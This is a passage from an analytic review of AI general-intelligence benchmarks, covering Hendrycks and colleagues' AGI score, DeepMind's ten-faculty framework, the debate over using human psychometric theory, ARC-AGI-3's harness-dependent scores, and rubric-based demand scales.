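Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability's 10 points among its narrower abilities. The split is equal for general knowledge, mathematics and speed, and unequal for the other seven. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points. Deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe) are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. The test of adaptation is a card-sorting task in which the test-taker must infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 lost 2 points on induction and 1 on adaptation. Most tasks across the ten abilities have counterparts in tests for people, but a few were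 clearly written for machines, such as the one on the quality of a synthesised voice.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task, give examples and sometimes suggest an existing dataset, but they don't set fixed questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, and graders can replace a test that has become too easy. However, two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect people to publish their own estimates. Readers would need to know how closely independent graders agree before relying on small differences between total scores.

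The 100% mark also describes an imagined person who is "highly proficient" at everything on the list, rather than the average of real people. A well-educated adult who has forgotten calculus and cannot spot a wrong note would score less than 100%, but nobody knows how much less.

GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the abilities that training on large amounts of text develops most directly. François Chollet, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of generality in AI should leave out such "crystallized" abilities and focus on learning new skills. If those three abilities were excluded, GPT-5 would score 40% and GPT-4 would score 13%.

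Hendrycks and colleagues consider the score of zero for long-term memory storage the most important result. Developers compensate for the missing memory with very long context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and for unreliable recall of facts with search tools. The paper calls these workarounds "capability contortions" and argues that a long context window is expensive and will not be enough for work that builds on weeks of experience.

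In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025, and other systems may have a different main weakness. Two models are also too few to test whether the ten abilities are the right ones, because any two abilities whose scores both changed will correlate perfectly, even if they are unrelated.

### How to combine ten scores

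As percentages of the maximum for each ability, GPT-5's scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. The total is their arithmetic mean:

$$\frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10} = 57$$

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero:

$$\sqrt[10]{90 \times 100 \times 100 \times 70 \times 40 \times 0 \times 40 \times 40 \times 60 \times 30} = 0$$

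Hendrycks and colleagues' view of intelligence fits the second calculation better than the first. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest components limit its power, and warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They call their weights one reasonable choice among many, provide the total "for convenience", and recommend reporting the whole profile. But the choice of rule still matters, because news reports and abstracts tend to quote a single number.

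Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, calls the issue compensability, meaning the extent to which strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to a family with one adjustable setting, $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores even more. Lowering $p$ without limit leaves only the lowest score. Fourati doesn't choose one setting but averages the results over the range from −1 to 1:

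$$\text{Coherence score} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} M_p \, dp$$

This gives 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. Fourati worked from an earlier total of 58 for GPT-5 and replaced every zero with a tiny positive number, because a single zero makes the geometric mean 0. The paper therefore reports 16 for GPT-5, although the true value is 0. The 16 has no real meaning because it depends on the number chosen to replace the zero, and 1 point out of 100 would have given about 39.

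The table below uses the corrected profile and keeps its score of 0 for long-term memory storage. The last column raises that score to 30 and leaves the others the same, a change that Fourati also considers.

| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 49 |
| Coherence score | 22 | 54 |

This improvement adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean, as much as raising speed from 30 to 60, but it changes the score far more under the other rules. A developer could therefore raise the average without improving memory, but would do best to work almost entirely on memory to raise the coherence score. The choice of rule is again a claim about whether abilities can substitute for one another. Using the arithmetic mean implies that they can, while using the geometric mean implies that each is indispensable.

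Fourati's evidence for the stricter view is mostly about people. Human abilities correlate positively, and limits on working memory or processing speed can hold back reasoning. The evidence about limits is relevant, but the correlations are not, because they can't show how badly the lack of one ability would affect the others. For example, people with strong legs tend to have strong arms too, but a weak arm does not stop anyone from walking.

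The strict rule also gives odd results when Fourati applies it to the narrower abilities. GPT-5's reasoning score drops from 70 to 19 or to 5, depending on the weights, mainly because of the card-sorting task. Its auditory score drops from 60 to nearly zero because GPT-5 got no points for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing speech sounds. Fourati concludes that the original scores were inflated. A likelier explanation is that the rule is wrong for hearing, since GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech and a person can hear without having a sense of rhythm.

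As outside support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which two versions scored about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's 7% is likewise close to its 6% on a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard. But these percentages measure different things, and easier or harder questions would have raised or lowered the benchmark scores. A better test would compare how well each rule predicts success at work outside the framework. The best rule may well depend on the work, since managing a project for six months requires remembering earlier weeks, unlike translating a letter.

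### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's framework of eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which require several basic faculties to work together. The team drew on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, as well as ability testing. Ryan Burnell also led the 2023 factor study of the HELM benchmarks described earlier.

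| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing information from the senses |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements or actions on a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on particular stimuli, thoughts or demands |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills from experience or instruction |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions from logical principles |
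| Metacognition | Knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses and switching between ways of thinking |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions in particular domains |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

DeepMind's team and Hendrycks and colleagues both started from human cognition but divided it differently. DeepMind's list has no separate faculty for mathematics or literacy, which together make up a fifth of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score. It also leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, although the team wants testers to measure it separately. DeepMind's list includes attention and metacognition, which are not among Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities. It also treats social understanding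 as one faculty, while Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over several abilities. The lists may just sort the same skills differently, but a weakness that stands out in one profile could be hidden within a broader category in the other.

DeepMind's protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks, several for each faculty. The tasks should each isolate one faculty, vary in difficulty and format, and stay private so that nobody can train on them. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Varying the format is sensible because answer format seemed to strongly affect agreement between benchmarks in the previous section.

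Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no total, so testers only have to combine task scores within each faculty, either by averaging them or with a method such as item response theory.

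Percentiles give the human comparison that the AGI score lacks, but they can exaggerate small differences. If 95% of people complete a simple attention task without a mistake, a system that makes one mistake can outperform at most 5% of them, so its percentile would be very low even though it did nearly everything right.

Burnell and colleagues also state a testable hypothesis, which is unusual for benchmark designers. They predict that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. If systems with a significant weakness in metacognition, for example, could do all such tasks, metacognition would not belong on the list.

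The hypothesis is too imprecise to test properly. In one of the team's example profiles, any score below the human median counts as a significant weakness. By definition, half of the human sample is below the median on each faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities correlate, so the true share is higher, but it can't exceed one half. At least half of all adults would count as having a significant weakness, so the median is a poor threshold for predicting failure at things that most adults can do.

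"Some real-world tasks" is also too vague, since nearly every system fails at something. A proper test would name the tasks in advance. For example, a system with poor memory should fail to follow an instruction a client gave last week but should still be able to summarise a document it has just been given.

Workarounds complicate this test because a system might follow last week's instruction by reading notes it wrote to itself. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind would count built-in tools as part of the system, so the notes would improve its memory score. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more inclined to see the notes as hiding a weakness. Burnell and colleagues admit that their choice has an awkward consequence, since it makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the harness around it.

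### Results since March 2026

The profiles in DeepMind's paper are of imaginary systems, and the company does not appear to have published a measured profile of a real one. The team considered existing benchmarks inadequate for measuring such profiles, with large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. To help fill such gaps, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's data-science competition platform. Entrants had a month to design tests for those four abilities or for executive functions. The prizes totalled $200,000, and results were due on 1 June.

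Public information about the hackathon's results is incomplete. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes how zxsimon and a teammate won a prize for a test of executive functions. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), a metacognition entry not known to have won a prize, tested seven models on 100 items each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 0.58, and a small open Google model scored lowest, at 0.30. Such scores can be used to rank models, but placing models on DeepMind's human scale also requires results from people on the same items.

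In November 2026, Google announced another test and another Kaggle contest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, 2026) describes 544 prompts that test the reliability of language models. The prompts aren't meant to measure the ten faculties, so more than eight months after DeepMind published its hypothesis, there is still little evidence for or against it.

### The case for starting with human theory

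Freiesleben defends borrowing from psychology on philosophical grounds. When people read that a model is good at reasoning, they assume much else about it, just as they would about a person. They might expect it to handle both a mathematical problem and a complicated legal case. A benchmark designer who uses the word should therefore say, before writing any questions, what reasoning consists of and what it should correlate with.

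He divides the work into four steps. First, the designer draws up a network that lists the tasks belonging to reasoning and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Second, the designer builds a test for each task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and checks each test separately. Third, the designer combines the task scores into ability scores and checks across many models whether the expected correlations appear. Fourth, if they don't, the designer revises either the tests or the network.

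Freiesleben recommends Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory as the first network because it has the most evidence and because a human theory keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to how readers will understand the word. He accepts that the theory describes human cognition and that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in language models. Models are also more practical to study than people, because it is easy to run another benchmark on the same models but hard for psychologists to get the same people to take dozens of tests.

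The fourth step is the weak point. Freiesleben advises researchers to suspect the benchmark first when theory and data conflict, because benchmark design is still immature. That is reasonable now, but it could let researchers dismiss almost any result that contradicts a human theory. Freiesleben acknowledges that changing the network also changes what "reasoning" means. The technical term would then move away from ordinary usage, and researchers would lose one of the two reasons for starting with a human theory.

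The theory is also hard to apply to a single model, because the network predicts a correlation between abilities across test-takers. Freiesleben suggests that a model with very high reasoning scores and very low working-memory scores would conflict with the theory. A person with those scores would be unusual, but one uneven profile cannot contradict the predicted correlation. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, reasoning rose from 0 to 70 and working memory from 20 to 40, so the two rose together even though the gap between them widened.

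### The case against

The main objection is that Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another, and models may differ in other ways. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human traits in models. They compare the practice to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm, where a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. Olawale Salaudeen co-authored both *Position* and *A Definition of AGI*.

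Their central requirement is measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way for different groups. If $X$ is the score on an item and $\xi$ is the ability it should measure, then people and models with the same ability must have the same chance of each score:

$$P(X \mid \xi, \text{person}) = P(X \mid \xi, \text{model})$$

The same score on a test of remembering digits, for example, could imply different things about a person and a language model. People can hold only a few items in mind, and the same limit affects how well they reason. A model that has the list in its context window may be able to copy it out even if it reasons badly. Researchers can check for this difference by comparing factor loadings between people and models.

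Much of Sühr and colleagues' evidence comes from personality tests, in which some questions are reversed so that agreement indicates the opposite trait. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores near the middle of the scale, where the human average also lies, and can look as if it has an ordinary human personality. Models' answers also vary in different patterns from people's. This is good evidence against using personality tests on models without first checking their validity, but it may not apply to tests of ability, which have right and wrong answers.

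A test may not work the same way for all models. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on law would raise its overall score more than training it on chemistry, and Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to call that gain an increase in general intelligence. The AGI score's equal weights avoid this imbalance, but a developer could still raise the total by training a model specifically on mathematics.

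Studies of models' abilities give the critics some support. When Ilić and Gignac grouped benchmarks under four abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, their statistical model failed. Kearns points out a similar problem in Burnell's study of HELM. Burnell had labelled each task with the ability it seemed to require, but the factor he called comprehension also included tasks labelled domain knowledge, commonsense reasoning and deductive reasoning. Neither result is decisive, because both studies used existing benchmarks that nobody had designed to isolate these abilities. Freiesleben could fairly reply that the tests were at fault.

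### Evidence from inside the models

The best evidence that models share some of the divisions between human abilities comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026). The study examined which neurons (the small processing units of a network) six language models used for 46 tasks. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on separate networks in the human brain.

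For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference. They then compared the most important 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they disrupted the neurons that mattered most for one task, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

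The finer divisions between tasks seem to appear only in models that can solve the problems. GPT-2, an old model that could not do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. This is evidence that the pattern does not come only from the vocabulary that tasks in the same domain share.

This is evidence about how individual models work, which factor analysis of scores cannot provide. It counts against the view that human categories are irrelevant to machines, but gives less support to either list of ten abilities. Han and colleagues took their four domains from brain research rather than from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Their study puts arithmetic and logic in one domain, while the AGI score counts them towards two abilities. They also did not test long-term memory, attention or metacognition as separate domains.

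### What the two sides disagree about

Hendrycks and colleagues can avoid much of the objection by treating their list as a composite. They define AGI by comparison with an educated adult, so they need a good inventory of what educated adults can do, and a century of ability testing is a sensible place to find one. For that purpose, the ten abilities need not correlate in models. DeepMind's team similarly concentrates on what a system can accomplish, not how, and concedes that some human faculties may be irrelevant to AI. But the engine analogy and DeepMind's hypothesis go beyond an inventory. Both concern how a weakness in one part affects a system's overall performance, which evidence about people cannot establish for models.

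A list of abilities based on differences among people may also omit abilities that nearly all healthy adults share, and a machine might lack one of them. Factor analysis of models similarly misses skills that every model has. DeepMind's broader range of sources helps here because studies of patients with brain damage can reveal these shared human abilities.

Sühr and colleagues would prefer researchers to develop new constructs that fit how models actually differ. They admit that this is hard, because nobody has settled what population of models a test should be calibrated on or whether a model counts as one individual or many, and models change quickly. New constructs would also need new names, and calling one of them "reasoning" would raise Freiesleben's concern about ordinary meaning again.

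The two sides are closer on that point than their titles suggest. Sühr and colleagues say that anyone who claims to measure a trait with a clear human counterpart must show that the scores make sense within the network established for humans. Freiesleben asks for much the same check. They differ mainly over what to do before the evidence is in. Freiesleben would use the human theory provisionally and revise it if necessary, while Sühr and colleagues would withhold the human interpretation. Their caution seems better for public claims about a model's intelligence, but Freiesleben's approach seems better for designing research, since a researcher has to start with some set of expectations.

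The check will be informative only if it includes predictions that could easily fail. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory predicts that broad abilities correlate positively, but in models, scale alone would produce the same result. Freiesleben's prediction that reasoning is unrelated to emotional intelligence could fail more easily, but a sample that mixes small and large models would probably contradict it because scale would raise both scores. A fair test would give models of similar scale tests built for each narrow ability, then compare the factor loadings with those from people who took the same tests. For the AGI score, that would require hand-graded results from dozens of models.

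## ARC-AGI-3: named components and a single score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 short puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Its designers name four components of intelligence that a player needs, but it gives each model a single score, unlike the ten-part profiles of general intelligence, which score each ability separately. The best score rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months, but the model that reached 100% scores about 30 points lower when it plays through different software.

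### The four components

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Players therefore get no instructions. They see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, can press a few keys and sometimes click, and must work out the rules and the goal by playing.

The paper defines exploration as acting to get information, and modelling as turning observations into a general picture of how the game works, good enough to predict what will happen next. It defines goal-setting as identifying desirable states without instructions, and planning and execution as finding a path to the goal and correcting course along the way.

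The list has changed. Two months earlier, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) named exploration, planning, memory, goal acquisition and alignment. The March list omits memory, which matters for interpreting the later scores. Goal-setting is also narrower in the games than in the definition. The paper mentions an agent's own "intrinsic drive", but every game has a fixed winning condition and the prompt states that the model's goal is to win, so a player has to infer the designer's goal rather than set its own.

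The games are meant to draw only on core knowledge, the basic understanding that people bring to any new situation. Players may need to know that objects persist and collide, that shapes have symmetries and insides, that things fall and bounce, and that some things act on purpose. The designers ban letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". These rules should reduce construct-irrelevant variance, because a player who has read more gains no obvious advantage.

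### How the score works

About ten members of the public tried each game, once, at a test centre in San Francisco. For each level, the foundation takes roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If that baseline is $h_l$ and a model needs $a_l$ actions, the model's score for level $l$ is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

(The equation printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the text limits a level to 115%.) A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and a model that completes only the first $k$ of a game's $n$ levels can't score more than those levels are worth:

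$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The final score is the average of $E$ over all games.

The formula counts every action equally. Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. One model uses 35 actions to explore and then wins in 5, while another explores for 5 and then needs 35 to win. Both take 40 actions and score 25%, although the first is weak at exploring and the second at planning. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) analyses the resulting trade-off between speed and depth, which arises because exploratory moves lower the score but a player needs some of them to learn the rules. The paper presents the action count as covering compute too, but a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

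A score of 100% is also well above what a typical person would get. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that at least two people solved each game, but only 2 of 14 people solved the game bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games.

### One game, step by step

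In the public game cd82, the player gets a container and some paint and has to copy a picture shown in the top left corner. This task involves all four components.

| Component | What cd82 requires |
|---|---|
| Exploration | Press keys and find that one turns the container and another dips or pours paint |
| Modelling | Work out that the container's orientation determines where the colour goes |
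| Goal-setting | Recognise the picture in the corner as something to copy |
| Planning and execution | Choose an order of turns and dips that reproduces it |

Eight of 11 people solved all six levels, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the model had found the turning key by its fourth action and seen the paint by its sixth, but never combined them to copy the picture.

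ARC Prize counts this as a failure of modelling. That is plausible, but Opus may instead have understood the container well enough and missed that the picture was a target, which would be a failure of goal-setting. We can't judge its planning, because it never had the right plan to attempt. When the components work in sequence, we can't tell from an early failure how good the player is at the rest.

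### Tracing a failure to a component

No game isolates a component, and the design rules make it unlikely that one could. Every game must contain several mechanics, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. Even a game with a single mechanic would require a player to find it, understand it and use it towards a goal. The designers publish scores for separate levels, so a reader can see that a model matched people on levels 1 to 3 and failed on level 4, but can't tell from the scores why it failed.

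A completed level can also be misleading, because a model can finish it without working out the rules. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the mistaken premise that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanic, which involved matching shapes and pushing, and Opus did not complete it. Its score for the game was 2.04%. The first of the seven levels is worth 1/28 of the game, or 3.57%, so Opus received about 57% of the available credit for that level despite having the mechanic wrong.

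ARC Prize found this by comparing 160 replays and reasoning records with written solutions. AI coding tools did the first pass and a person checked the findings. Opus tended to settle on a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea without committing to it. Both also mistook games for familiar ones such as Tetris and Frogger, so the ban on cultural symbols had not kept prior knowledge out. Their overall scores, 0.18% and 0.43%, do not distinguish these kinds of failure. The comparison between the models is a little uneven because GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a separate run in which ARC Prize prompted it to explain itself.

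### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the private games that ARC Prize uses for official results. In July, GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's results table. In September, ARC Prize began reporting results from two harnesses: a "standard" one, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes, and a "provider adapter", in which it can also use memory features built by its developer.

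| Model | Standard | Provider adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the foundation's December results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% for Fable 5.2 in November. ARC Prize's results table lists 97.7% for that model without naming the harness, but only the adapter is consistent with that entry.

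The choice of harness changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness but trails both OpenAI models on the adapter. The choice can also make progress look faster than it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" the benchmark at 99.9%, but the same model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's own software, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The 62.7% is the fair figure to compare with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, and it is still a large gain of about 55 percentage points in two months.

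### What the adapter supplied

OpenAI had looked into the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly at games that seemed well within its abilities. It found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so on each move the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and its brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 frames, only slightly more than Opus 4.7 used on the first level of ka59.

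OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and had older material summarised instead of deleted. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of GPT-6 Astra show the same pattern.

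Those tests, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also varied how much the model reasoned before each move. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even when reasoning was set to "none". More reasoning per move therefore did not fully make up for remembering less of the game. If the "none" setting switches hidden reasoning off, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, and the gain must have come from keeping a fuller record of what had happened.

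Neither change gives a model any information about a game's rules or aim. The adapter therefore differs from harnesses built for particular games, which ARC Prize has good reason to exclude from its official scores. For example, a Duke University harness that let a model search its own history with code raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. The Duke team had developed the harness with three other games in mind, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that such harnesses do not work reliably on games their builders have not seen.

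### What a gap of 30 points means

GPT-6.2 Astra is the same trained model on both harnesses. Since it scores 100% with the adapter, it can evidently explore, model, infer goals and plan as well as these games require. Its lower score on the standard harness is therefore poor evidence that it lacks any of these four abilities. On that harness, it has trouble carrying the results from one move to the next. This requires memory, which was on the January list of components but not the March list.

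Whether those lost points should count against the model depends on how the construct is defined. Human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so a harness that erases a model's thoughts makes the comparison with people less equal. On this view, much of the gap is construct-irrelevant variance. ARC Prize replies that the standard harness supplies everything needed to solve each game, lets the model decide what to write down, and is the same for all providers. It expects a future AGI to cope with those conditions.

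Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different abilities. The adapter score seems the better measure of the four components as the paper defines them. The standard score measures those four plus skill at keeping notes, and if ARC Prize wants that skill to count, it should list memory as a component again. Equal treatment is also hard to achieve. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether the standard tests used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models, one that lacked features available for Claude. Fable 5.2's smaller gap could reflect better notes, or partly a difference of this kind.

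The gap can't show which components get worse when a model forgets. The model might repeat experiments, lose a rule it had worked out, forget the goal or abandon a plan halfway. A score of 70.3% also doesn't mean that the model has 70% of the ability, because very different performances can produce similar scores. A model that completes every level with 19% more actions than the baseline gets about 70%. A model that matches the baseline on the first five levels of every six-level game and fails the last gets about the same (15/21, or 71%). Another could play seven games in ten perfectly and complete no levels in the rest.

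ARC Prize's observations make the first of these unlikely. It found that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics, although it had expected models to solve games with many more actions than people need. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. Most of the missing points on the standard harness therefore probably come from levels that models never finished.

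### One number or several

The designers' case for a single score follows from their idea of intelligence. ARC Prize describes it as a conversion ratio, the efficiency with which a player turns information from the environment into a working strategy. On this definition, exploration and planning are stages of one process, and someone who is good at each separately but can't combine them on a new problem lacks the main ability the score is meant to measure. Unlike the average of ten abilities, the score doesn't require anyone to decide how much weight to give planning relative to exploration. The game combines them, so a player who explores well but never forms a plan doesn't finish the level. This fits Messick's principle that a test should combine its parts as the construct does, though the designers still had to choose weights for the levels.

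The main argument for separate scores is that they would make the results more useful. In March, all the leading models scored close to zero, and developers couldn't tell from the score what to improve. By November, the best models scored close to 100% with the adapter, so the score no longer distinguished them. Someone choosing a model for office work would also want to know whether it fails at inferring goals or at planning, since clear instructions can make up for poor goal inference but not for poor planning.

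A designer could score the components separately without building a separate test for each. Some players could get the game with its goal written out, and others could get it with its rules explained. The improvement in each case would estimate how much that component had limited the players' performance, while leaving the rest of the game intact. The foundation already does something similar for people. It compares the fewest actions anyone needed on a first attempt with the fewest needed by someone who knows the game, and attributes the difference to exploring and learning the rules.

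By the benchmark's own measure, GPT-6 Astra learned these games more efficiently than people did, but ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI. The definition includes "any skill a human can", but the games are a small sample of such skills, with predictable rules and fixed endings. This is construct underrepresentation, which component scores would not fix. ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports is due in early 2027, is meant to test whether a system can come up with new ideas, which is not one of the four components.

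## Demand scales: rating each question by the abilities it requires

ARC-AGI-3 has four named components, but its score does not show which of them a model lacked when it failed. One remedy is to record how much of each ability every question requires. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 18 rating scales. BenchMIRT also describes individual questions, but it infers what they depend on from the answers of 100 models. Zhou and colleagues instead have a rater read each question, so they can profile one model without data on others.

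### The scales and their levels

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, abstraction, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
| Knowledge | Applied, formal, natural and social sciences, and everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty | Atypicality (how unusual the question is) and volume (how long it takes a competent person) |

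Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to "5+", and a rubric describes every level and gives three example questions for it. The team uses the Sally–Anne test as one illustration. In this test, a child must realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. The test might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The last group of scales measures sources of construct-irrelevant variance. Ten easy sums marked as one question are harder than a single sum, but they need no more quantitative reasoning, so only the volume rating should rise. Another scale rates how unusual a question is, because an unusual question is less likely to have appeared in the training data. Unguessability is the chance that a random guess fails, which is 75% for a question with four options.

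The team tied the levels to how rare a correct answer is among people, so that level 3 would mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$. The formal definition uses the highest $l$ for which 95% of random groups of $10^l$ people would include someone with the right answer. That must be a slip for "lowest", because a larger group is always more likely to include such a person. With that correction, level 3 covers questions that about 0.3% to 3% of people can answer.

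Nobody measured those percentages when writing the rubrics. It is also unclear how they apply to a question with several demands, which has a level on each of the 18 scales but only one success rate. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) later proposed a way to calibrate the levels against the world population.

### Rating by language model

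Zhou and colleagues applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. This required 289,944 ratings, far too many for people to produce, so they used GPT-4o.

Five members of the team checked GPT-4o's ratings on 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. They discussed any item on which their ratings differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority vote. GPT-4o's agreement with the final human ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0 means random ratings and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters' agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83.

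Those figures are less impressive than they sound, because two raters who always differ by one level on a six-level scale would score 0.83 on this index. Errors of that size may largely cancel out over thousands of items, but they make the profile of a single question imprecise. All five raters also co-wrote the paper, so their agreement does not show that outsiders would apply the rubrics the same way.

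GPT-4o, which rated the questions, was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes were the easiest to predict. It probably wasn't just rating how hard the questions were for itself, because when Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead, the predictions were about as accurate and GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. A much smaller rater, with 8 billion parameters, agreed less with the human consensus (0.74) and gave somewhat worse predictions.

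### From ratings to an ability level

To measure a model's logical reasoning, one would ideally use questions that require nothing else. Hardly any exist. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep, for each level of logical reasoning, only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a curve:

$$P(\text{success at demand } d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(a-d)}}$$

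Here $a$ is the model's ability and $s$ is the steepness of the curve. This is the formula from item response theory, except that the difficulty comes from the rubric instead of other test-takers' results. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model should get only half of the level-4 questions right.

Suppose an invented model has these results on questions where logical reasoning is the highest demand or ties for it:

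| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% |

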